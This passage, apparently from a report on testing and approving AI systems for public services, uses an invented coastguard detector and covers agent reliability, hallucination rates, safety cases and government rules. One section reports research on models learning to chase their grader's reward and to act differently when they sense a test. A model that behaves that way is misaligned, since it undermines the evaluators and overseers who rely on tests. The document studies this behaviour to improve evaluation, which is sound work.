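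They ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it. They also had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction, made the tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose much more. On τ-bench the gains were moderate, but on GAIA there were hardly any. The averages combine very different trends:

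- **Calibration** improved noticeably, with the Claude models doing particularly well.
- **Compliance with rules** improved too. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.
- **Outcome consistency** stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
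- **Sensitivity to rephrasing** varied widely between models. The newest ones generally did only modestly better.
- **Discrimination** improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse.

Most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, so their weakness on rephrasing is odd. An agent that can recover from a server error may still fail when a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This weakness is more worrying for a public service, because staff have no control over how frightened people word their requests, whereas they can repair a server.

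Better calibration is of limited use without better discrimination. An agent that always reports the same confidence, like the detector that gives every image the same score, can't help an officer decide which incident records to check.

#### Why safety has its own score

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but leave safety out. They calculate safety as

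1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks would score 0.99, and averaging this with the other dimensions would hide the catastrophes. The researchers want organisations to treat any fall in the safety metrics as a hard constraint instead.

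Keeping the score separate solves only part of the problem. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, because 0.04 × 0.25 is 0.01. The coastguard should therefore ask for the number of severe violations, such as "sent the lifeboat to the wrong harbour twice in 200 reports".

#### How far the results reach

The study covers two benchmarks and uses one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) for each. Rabanser and colleagues expect that other scaffolds could give quite different results. An accuracy of 80% on only 26 airline tasks could have a 95% margin of error of about 15 points when used to estimate accuracy on similar tasks. Repeating the same tasks would not reduce that margin much if each task's result seldom changes.

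A language model judged the safety violations, so its mistakes are part of the result. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures that sometimes give the best accuracy. The published consistency formula also lacks the correction for a small number of runs, which makes every model look more consistent. None of these problems obviously explains why accuracy rose so much faster than consistency. But the choice of metrics and the equal weights are subjective, as the researchers admit, so the overall score is less informative than its components.

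When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks, predictability and safety scores rose for almost every agent. An agent that solves a task with high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The same would happen if the coastguard's own test reports had wrong answers, so two experienced officers should agree on the right response to each report before it is given to the agent.

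### Whether more capable models will solve the problem

An agent that succeeded on every task would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully state 100% confidence each time. Why, then, measure reliability separately when developers are already improving accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, and current models fall far short of that on realistic tasks. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can behave as differently as the erratic and steady agents do. Benchmark accuracy also doesn't measure what happens when somebody rephrases the instructions.

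The objection is somewhat stronger than they suggest, because under their own formula an agent with accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². The minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy, which is the erratic agent's score, and 0.96 at 99% accuracy. Outcome consistency therefore depends partly on accuracy, and on easy tasks the best models may soon show little inconsistency to measure.

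A benchmark score of 99% would not be enough to show that the coastguard could rely on an agent. At that accuracy, an agent that handles 2,000 reports a year still gets 20 wrong, and it matters a great deal whether those 20 are unpredictable or are all the reports from a particular harbour. Accuracy may also be lower on the reports people actually send, which are usually less tidy than benchmark tasks.

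Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. Like the Ministry of Defence, they want more reliability from systems whose work nobody checks.

### Guessing instead of declining to answer

An agent that lacks a fact can mark it as missing or make one up. If a distress report gives no position, an invented position is much worse than a blank field, because the lifeboat will go to the wrong place.

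Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, measures this with difficult factual questions in subjects such as law, health and engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it did not get right, not to half of all questions.

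Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining these figures gives a fuller picture for four models:

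| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate in the table, but it gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 because it answers more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon answers far fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.2, but it is the better choice if a wrong answer is more than about four times as bad as no answer. An invented position in a distress report is surely worse than that, since an officer who sees a blank can ring the caller back.

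Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium effort, so the coastguard should test a model at the reasoning effort it plans to use.

Ordinary grading encourages guessing because it gives marks for right answers and takes none away for wrong ones, so models and the companies training them gain when the models attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 marks on average by guessing. If the test also takes away a mark for each wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.6 marks on average. Developers can evidently reduce guessing when they try. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on an earlier set of questions, the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy.

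A supplier's own figure may be very different. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%. OpenAI described its changes to the post as fixes to give its best estimate of performance. The gap between 2% and 51% is too large to be explained by sampling error. Most likely, the tests used different questions or the rates were calculated from different totals. Buyers should ask what total a hallucination rate is based on.

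The coastguard also needs a rate for its own task. It can write 200 reports that each lack one important detail, such as the position, the number of people or the colour of the boat, and count how often the agent makes up the missing detail.

### Models that respond to the grader

All these tests assume that a system will behave in service as it did in the test, but training can undermine that assumption. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another program, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what users want, or to produce whatever it predicts the grader will reward. On most tests both lead to the same behaviour, so evaluators cannot tell from a high score which one the model has learned.

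*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a method for distinguishing a model that pursues its grader's reward from one that tries to do what users want. The researchers train a model further on invented documents to change what it "believes" about its grader, then check whether its behaviour changes. For example, programmers can write the same operation as a loop or in a shorter form called a list comprehension. If the documents state that the grader rewards list comprehensions and the model starts to write them, it could be pursuing the grader's reward, but it could also have inferred that users want list comprehensions.

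Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore use documents to teach the model that a grader rewards one thing while users or developers want another, so the model's behaviour has to favour one side. They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, and later versions favoured the grader more.

The result comes from a single run without safety training, on a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. It shows that reinforcement learning can push a model in this direction, but not how common the problem is in products on sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, but this is a commentator's impression, not a measurement.

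If an agent behaves differently when it sees signs that it is being graded, a test that contains those signs won't show how it behaves in ordinary use. Most public bodies cannot retrain a supplier's model on invented documents, but the coastguard can make its test reports hard to recognise. It can copy the format, spelling mistakes and arrival times of real reports and put the staged ones in the ordinary queue, after warning the stations not to launch in response to them.

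Suppose the agent raises the alert for 98% of 300 reports that are obviously part of a test and for 90% of 300 similar ones hidden in the queue. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance. The obvious test reports might be easier, though, so officers should first check that both sets are equally difficult, ideally by writing all 600 together and dividing them at random. Officers should also mark a sample of the agent's work themselves. If the only judge is another language model, an agent that has learned to satisfy such judges could score better than it deserves.

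### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot, running on Microsoft's AI service, to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. According to THE CITY (2024), Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, told a panel in March 2024 that the bot had "garnered trust". Kim also mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds, and said that this "can't happen to government".

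That same month, The Markup and THE CITY reported that the bot was advising businesses to break the law. Its answers included claims that businesses could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Rabanser and colleagues cite the bot as an example of a system that passed internal assessments and then failed in use.

The bot's answers also varied. When The Markup asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, the bot wrongly said no. When Quartz asked the same question, it said yes. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and the bot firmly said no. THE CITY and The Markup then asked that question twice in the same words, and both answers were drastically different from the one the lawyer got. The journalists suspected that the city was changing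 the bot at the time, so their comparison can't separate random variation from the effect of an update. Either way, the advice a business owner got depended on when they asked. To tell the two causes apart, testers should freeze the version before they measure consistency.

The city kept the bot online and added warnings. The Associated Press (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams conceded the bot was "wrong in some areas". The page told visitors not to use the responses as professional advice, but the bot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice. In NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" and criticised the city for releasing unproven software without oversight.

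The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city later improved some answers and seemed to limit the questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

A modest test before the launch would probably have caught the worst errors. City lawyers could have written 100 common questions with correct answers, including one on the minimum wage, which the bot could not answer correctly. Testers could then have put each question in five wordings and run each wording five times, for 2,500 answers. If the bot gets a question wrong in one run out of five, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, while 25 independent runs will miss it only 0.4% of the time.

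## Combining the evidence into a decision to deploy

In tests, the coastguard's rebuilt detector missed 5 of 900 volunteers in daylight and 7 of 100 at dusk. It works in haze or in a strong wind, but not in both together, and a printed lifejacket can hide its wearer from it. Somebody has to use these results to decide whether to deploy the detector. One shortcut is to give accuracy, reliability, robustness and security a mark each and take the average.

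### What an average hides

In the tests under attack, the standard product finds 99% of people in ordinary clothing and 10% of people in patterned lifejackets, while the hardened product finds 98.2% and 60%. A plain average favors the hardened product, 79.1% to 54.5%, but it gives equal weight to the two groups, as if half the people in the water wore the pattern. The standard product finds more people if fewer than about 1.6% wear it, as calculated earlier.

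The weights have some meaning in this case because both figures count people found, but nobody can say how many points of calibration error a good password audit offsets.

The four properties also depend on one another. The coastguard can't rely on a measured miss rate if somebody could have altered the test labels or swapped the model after the test, so accuracy depends on security. A claim of reliability covers only the listed operating conditions, and what happens to people outside those conditions depends on robustness and the handover to a lookout. Hardening a detector against attack can also make it worse at detecting small or blurred figures.

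Suppose that of every 100 people who come into view, 95 wear ordinary clothes in the listed conditions, where the detector misses 1%. Four appear outside those conditions, where a slow handover leaves 30% unseen. One wears the pattern, which hides 90% of its wearers. The overall miss rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.04 × 30% + 0.01 × 90% = 3.05%

More than two-thirds of the misses come from 5% of people. If the supplier halved the ordinary miss rate, the overall miss rate would fall only to about 2.6%. A faster handover that left 5% unseen instead of 30% would lower it to 2.05%. Tampering cannot be added to this sum, because an intruder who raises the alarm threshold changes the miss rate for everyone at once.

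### Five measures on 500 models

In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Corso, Karamadian and colleagues at Stanford University studied whether properties like these tend to go together. They evaluated more than 500 image models on three tasks: naming animals in pictures from wildlife cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, and finding breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. The tests included realistic shifts. In the cancer task, for example, the training images came from three hospitals and the shifted test images came from two others.

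The researchers gave every model five scores between 0 and 1 and averaged them, with equal weights, into a "holistic reliability" score. The table shows how they calculated each score and what the method gives for two detectors: the dummy that never raises an alarm, and an invented detector that finds most people but is easy to attack.

| Property | How the score works | Dummy | Working detector |
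|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | Accuracy on new data like the training data | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Performance under shift | Accuracy on shifted data divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over three shifts | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Resistance to attack | Accuracy on slightly altered images divided by ordinary accuracy | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Calibration | 1 minus twice the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers | 1.00 | 0.95 |
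| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Area under the curve for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The dummy gets the highest score, although it would miss every person in the water. It always answers "no person", so no shift or attack can change its answer. If 2% of the images in every test show a person and it always states 98% confidence, it is also perfectly calibrated. But it would score zero on a measure of how many people it finds. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that their average loses detail, that accuracy is not the only possible measure of performance, and that the application should determine the weights.

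Their main finding does not rely on the average. They grouped the models by the technique used to build them, subtracted each group's mean from its members' scores, and compared the five properties in pairs. For most pairs, a straight-line relationship with one score accounted for less than 20% of the variation in the other (R² below 0.2). So if a model is more accurate than others of its type, a buyer can infer little about whether it is better calibrated or harder to attack. Corso and colleagues see this as another sign of underspecification, the problem that D'Amour and colleagues found in models with equal test scores.

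There were exceptions. On all three tasks, models that coped better with shifts also tended to be better calibrated. More accurate models tended to be slightly easier to attack.

However, the independence is partly a result of the method. Some techniques improved several properties at once, but subtracting the group means removes this effect. Combining several models into an ensemble raised the average score by 0.12, and adapting a large pre-trained model raised it by about 0.08. Dividing accuracy under shift by ordinary accuracy also gives the same score, 0.8, to a model that falls from 90% to 72% and one that falls from 60% to 48%. This hides a link found on two of the three tasks, where the more accurate models were generally more accurate on shifted images too.

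Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) funded the research and published a summary of it, *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*. The summary also argues that if a change in training can improve one measured property without changing the other four, it may also leave unmeasured properties unchanged, including performance in real use. A supplier could then improve its scores year after year without making the product more dependable.

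This is an argument by analogy, since the study had no data from systems in service. The summary comes from the same project, so it is not an outside critique. It also makes the improvements sound more isolated than they were. For example, it says data augmentation (training on slightly edited copies of images) had no clear benefit for calibration, although the paper reports that the best models built this way gained most in calibration. The conclusion for a buyer is still sound. If the coastguard cares about people missed on winter patrols, it should measure people missed on flights as much like winter patrols as possible, rather than rely on laboratory scores.

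Corso and colleagues set no pass marks, because the failure rate people will tolerate depends on the use. They consider it straightforward to compare models but much harder to decide when one is reliable enough.

### A safety case for the detector

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often decide whether to deploy a system with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They divide the main claim into supporting claims and attach evidence to each one. A good safety case also records the assumptions behind each claim and the findings that would defeat it.

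The coastguard's top claim is that its four stations can safely rely on the detector between sunrise and sunset, within the listed operating conditions, without lookouts watching every picture. "Safely" means missing no more than one person a year. After the stress tests, the coastguard removed the combination of force 6 winds and visibility below 5 km from the listed conditions. The evidence below is invented.

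| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 2% of people | 5 misses in 900 daylight scenes, each with a different volunteer | Next winter's patrols resemble the test flights | Far more dark wetsuits than expected, or test volunteers who also appear in the training images |
| Officers can handle the false alarms | False alarms on 4.1% of images in a three-month silent pilot, about 82 a day | Officers look at the eightieth alarm as carefully as the first | Officers who dismiss staged alarms that show a real person |
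| A lookout takes over when conditions become too bad | 30 handover trials, all completed within two minutes | Staff notice when haze and wind combine | A single warning that nobody answers |
| Nobody can switch off or weaken the detector unnoticed | An access audit and six weeks of attempts by an outside team | Real attackers have no more access or time than the team had | An unexplained change to the threshold, or a stolen administrator's password |

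The evidence is stronger in some rows than in others. Five misses in 900 scenes put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 1.2% with 95% confidence, comfortably within the requirement. Thirty handovers without a failure show only that fewer than about 10% will fail, so the coastguard should run more of them, which costs little. The security claim covers people who interfere with the detector but not people who hide from it. The case therefore has to list patterned lifejackets separately as a known weakness and explain the coastguard's response, which is to have lookouts go back to watching every picture whenever the police warn of smuggling.

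Doubts about the supporting claims also add up. If the four claims were independent and reviewers gave each a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Even if the claims are not independent, the top claim can be no more certain than the least certain claim it depends on.

Only the first two rows concern what the model does with an image. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by safety consultants for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), recommends this emphasis. It advises analysts to study the whole system, including people, before the learned component, because it is hard to list the ways that component could cause harm.

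The Ministry of Defence also says that teams who test a system on one set of equipment and will operate it on another must analyse the differences and deal with them. The coastguard ran its tests on its own computers. If the supplier plans to compress the model to run on board the drones, the results from the 900 scenes will have come from a slightly different detector, and the coastguard should run the recorded flights through the compressed version before relying on those results.

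### A person and a machine watching the same pictures

Many safety cases include a claim that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose the coastguard keeps an observer watching the same pictures as the detector. The detector misses 2% of people, and observers on long shifts miss 10%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%, of people. With 50 people in view each year, that averages one person missed by both every ten years.

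But sun glare on the water troubles both of them. Suppose it affects a tenth of scenes:

| | Share of scenes | Detector misses | Observer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% | 11% | 55% | 6.05% |
| No glare | 90% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All scenes | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0.65% |

The overall miss rates are still 2% and 10%, but the two together now miss more than three times as many people, or about one every three years. About 93% of those people are in glare. In general, the share that both miss is the product of the two average miss rates plus their covariance, which measures how far the two rates rise and fall together from scene to scene. Here that is 0.2% + 0.45% = 0.65%. Even this is too low if both also tend to miss people in dark wetsuits, because it is calculated as if misses were independent within glare.

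To discover this, the coastguard has to show the detector and the observers the same scenes and count the people both miss, because testing them separately would not reveal joint misses. It would need 460 scenes without a joint miss to support a limit of 0.65%, and 1,497 to support 0.2%, by the arithmetic used earlier for tests without a miss. The coastguard may do better to spend the money on a check that fails in different circumstances, such as a thermal camera, or to fly the drones with the sun behind them.

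Observers may also watch less carefully when they can rely on a detector. If their miss rate rose from 10% to 30%, the observer and detector together would miss 0.6% even if their errors were independent.

The duty officer in the coastguard's original plan is a different kind of check. The officer sees only the images that set off an alarm, so cannot rescue anyone the detector has missed, and may wrongly dismiss a real alarm. If that happens to 3% of real alarms, the miss rate rises from 2% to

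2% + 98% × 3% = 4.9%

The officer is still worth having, because without one the coastguard would launch a lifeboat for every false alarm, such as a buoy. But this human check also means that more people are missed, as well as reducing false launches. A safety case that includes only the statement "a human reviews the output" leaves out which of the two errors the human can correct. The Ministry of Defence requires an analysis of how teams divide tasks between people and AI, partly to show how people contribute to safety. Adelard warns that operators may have to diagnose faults in the AI as they emerge, which would be hard for an officer who sees more than two hundred false alarms for every real one.

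### Whether safety cases invite confirmation

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has made this criticism for years and argues that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

The best-known example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft. The manufacturer finished it in 2005, and in September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case could have prevented the accident. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, so they treated the work as a formality, and the contractor left many hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having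 people who knew the aircraft write them. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write them. Some engineers now list the reasons to doubt each claim and remove them one at a time, so that confidence comes from eliminating doubts rather than accumulating supporting evidence. The last column of the coastguard's table does this on a small scale. Others rely on a reviewer who had no part in the project. Defenders also argue that a regulator without a safety case must fall back on a checklist, which people can complete just as thoughtlessly and which cannot cover hazards its writers never met.

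These replies are reasonable, but a column headed "what would defeat it" is of little use unless somebody checks for the problems it lists. The coastguard's table would look the same if nobody had compared the volunteers with the people in the training images. For each entry, the case should record who checked, for how long and what they found. Those people should not report to the manager whose project depends on the answer. Fixing the pass mark before the test, as the coastguard did, also guards against bias.

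### The possible decisions

The coastguard can deploy the detector as planned, rely on it only in certain conditions, keep a person in charge, run a pilot, reject it, or combine some of these options. To compare some of them, suppose that 45 of the 50 people a year come into view in daylight and five at dusk, and that lookouts miss 7% of them by day and 20% at dusk. The detector's miss rates in the table come from the 1,000 test scenes.

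| Decision | People missed per year |
|---|---|
| Refuse: lookouts only | 4.15 |
| Restrict: detector by day, lookouts at dusk | 1.25 |
| Deploy: detector alone, by day and at dusk | 0.60 |
| Keep a person watching at dusk: detector by day, both at dusk | 0.32 if their misses are independent, at most 0.60 |

The safety of restricting a system depends on what takes over from it. The written requirement supports restricting the detector to daylight, since its miss rate of 7% at dusk is far over the limit. But people in the water at dusk would then depend on lookouts, who miss 20%. The 7% comes from only 100 scenes, and the true rate could be as high as about 13%, which is still better than the lookouts' rate. So at dusk the coastguard should leave the detector switched on but not rely on it.

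Refusing to deploy the system also causes harm, which in this example is three or four more missed people a year. Refusal is the right decision when the claim requires a failure rate too low for any affordable test to demonstrate, when somebody has a strong motive to exploit the remaining weakness, or when a written rule would be enough. It may also be right when the only favourable evidence comes from a supplier that won't allow an independent test.

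A pilot makes sense if the agency can answer the open question quickly and safely by using the system in operation. It can do this for false alarms and handovers, but not for misses.

In the example, the coastguard relies on the detector by day and has lookouts watch alongside it at dusk. The approval expires after a year and specifies the model version, the threshold and the conditions, so a new version needs a new decision.

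### What governments require before use

A real coastguard would have to design this process within existing rules. The five sets of rules below differ in who makes the decision and what evidence that person must have. None contains a numerical pass mark for a system like the detector.

| Rules | Who decides | Evidence before use | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies: memorandum M-25-21 | The official who signs to accept the risk | Testing, an impact assessment and an independent review | The agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing |
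| US defence: Manual 5000.101 | The authority for the purchase, with results from independent testers | Tests on data that developers have never seen, including attacks | The director of operational testing approves them for systems under oversight |
| UK defence: JSP 936 | Anyone from a local manager to a minister, depending on the risk | Risk assessments, verification data and, for safety risks, a safety case | Teams that cannot yet comply plan a route to compliance |
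| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Mostly the supplier, which assesses its own product | Declared accuracy, with robustness and cybersecurity suited to the purpose | National authorities can allow urgent use for a limited time |
| UK nuclear sites | The operator makes the case and the regulator assesses it | A safety case showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable | No fixed list of tests to waive |

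#### United States: civilian agencies

OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, but it does not cover AI in national security systems. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

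Before deployment, an agency must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it cannot see the model or the code, it can query the service, or give the supplier test data and collect the results, though the second option lets the supplier see the test. The agency must also complete an impact assessment that compares the AI with existing practice, describes the data and sets out the costs. Someone in the agency who was not involved in the development then reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see the comments and sign.

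OMB encourages agencies to give that job to officials who answer for the programme's results. These officials will bear the consequences, but they are also the people who most want the system. The reviewer works for the same agency, so nobody outside it has to agree.

A chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after a written assessment that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power downwards, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency publishes a summary. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. People who need rescue at sea cannot opt out of a coastguard's pilot, which is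 another reason to run it silently.

#### United States: defence

DoD (2024) issued Manual 5000.101 for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, effective 9 December 2024. Under its strongest provision, testers share an ordinary test set with developers but also keep an independent one that developers never see and that has no cases in common with the other sets. The independent set must represent real operations and include unfamiliar examples. A "trusted agent" helps build and maintain it, and the collection is meant to grow over time.

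Testers must also try poisoning the data, deceiving the model and extracting information from it. They evaluate the model as part of the complete system, including its operators. Contracts should give testers access to the training data and the model. The coastguard could use most of these rules as written.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the detector did. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover an agent that reads distress reports, even though the agent's behaviour is harder to test than the detector's.

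#### United Kingdom: defence

Under JSP 936 (version 1.1, November 2024), every use of AI is rated for ethical risk, which includes physical harm. Critical and severe risks go to the Ministry of Defence's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, while individual commands and similar organisations deal with moderate and minor ones. Each of these organisations must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board sends the department an annual statement of assurance.

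The rating depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This is sensible, but an optimistic view of the safeguards lowers both the rating and the seniority of the person who has to approve them. A team that assumed an observer and a detector would jointly miss 0.2%, when the true figure was 0.65%, might never have to show that estimate to anyone senior enough to challenge it. Someone independent should check the claimed effect of the safeguards before the team settles on a rating.

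The covering note describes the policy as, in many ways, an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, so suppliers should check for a later version before they sign a contract.

#### European Union

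Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their life. Suppliers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. They must also guard against poisoned data and altered inputs. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for dispatching emergency services, which might cover the detector. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for defence.

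Because "appropriate" has no numerical threshold, a supplier could declare the 98.8% accuracy from the earliest test, and a buyer would still have to ask how many people the detector missed. Suppliers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A public body should check which date applies to its supplier, but it can write the same duties into a contract regardless.

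#### Nuclear sites in the United Kingdom

British nuclear regulation sets goals and leaves operators to show how they meet them. An operator that wants to use AI must argue in its safety case that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable. In British law, this means reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

That differs from the coastguard's 2% limit. Suppose a cheap camera filter would halve a detector's misses in glare. If the detector already missed only 1.2% of people, the coastguard wouldn't require the filter, but a nuclear operator in the same position would have to fit it.

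ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through two proposed uses of AI. Both used supervised learning to interpret images, much as the detector does. The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposals could not fit within the existing rules. ONR stresses that this is not a formal regulatory position and that a separate, independent team would assess any real application. ONR knows of only a few operational uses of AI at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety functions. It suggests that operators may need extra protective measures at first, until they understand the risks better.

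#### Waivers and narrow definitions

Strict requirements achieve little if an agency can easily avoid them. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has given its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans on prohibited uses. Experts quickly expressed concern. The department includes the US Coast Guard, so the policy would affect anyone who wanted to deploy a system like the detector there.

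Some waivers are justified. If a storm had grounded every lookout plane and an untested detector was the only way to search, people would die if officials insisted on testing it with 900 volunteers first. But that reason applies to one system for a few days, and a written waiver can state both limits. An unlimited power to waive requirements makes the safeguard depend on one official's judgement.

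An agency can also avoid the rules by deciding that they don't apply. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the US government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs more risk management. Under M-25-21, much depends on whether the output is a "principal basis" for a decision. OMB's wording allows a use to be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a coastguard would have little room to argue that its detector's output is not a principal basis because an officer decides on every launch.

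## Checking reliability after deployment

The coastguard's approval for its detector lasts a year, but the evidence behind it can go out of date sooner. A new kind of tow float may become popular, salt may scratch the camera lenses, or the supplier may replace the model. After months of false alarms, officers may also dismiss more of the real alarms.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of research on monitoring, distinguishes natural changes, such as new habits among users, from faults in the data supply. The two need different repairs. If a software update makes the drones compress their images too much, the coastguard should reverse the update. If a new kind of float comes into use, the model may need retraining.

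### Errors that nobody sees

A system's decisions affect which of its errors are discovered. Every false alarm appears on an officer's screen, but no alert appears when the detector misses somebody. If the detector becomes less sensitive, it misses more people but also raises fewer false alarms, so the alarm log may look better.

Tax offices have a similar problem if they audit only the returns that a model flags. They can reduce it by also auditing a random sample of unflagged returns. If about 5% of unflagged returns contain errors, a sample of 400 will estimate that share to within about two percentage points.

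Random sampling would not help the coastguard much, because people in the water are so rare. Suppose the detector misses one person in a year, who appears in three of the 700,000 images that set off no alarm. Somebody who checked 10,000 of those images at random would have only a 4% chance of coming across that person, after about 167 hours of work at a minute per image. The coastguard can use other sources:

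- **Images just below the alarm threshold.** An officer can check the 20 highest-scoring silent images each day in 20 minutes. This finds near misses, but not people to whom the detector gave a very low score.
- **Reports from elsewhere.** Staff can compare emergency calls, lifeboat records and coroners' findings with the drones' routes to see whether a drone passed over someone without an alarm. People whom nobody reported will still be absent.
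- **Staged swimmers.** Volunteers with position trackers enter the water on days that the officers don't know about. This is expensive, but the coastguard knows exactly how many people the detector should have found.

All three depend on good records. For each image, the coastguard should log the time, place, camera, weather, model version, score and threshold, and later add the officer's decision and any information about who was there. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practice, recommends recording such signals separately because this exposes gaps such as delayed outcomes or biased feedback. The coastguard has to keep images that triggered no alert for some months, since a coroner's finding may come late. Most will show beaches and boats whose owners never agreed to long-term storage, so it should restrict access and set a deletion date.

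### How long a decline takes to show

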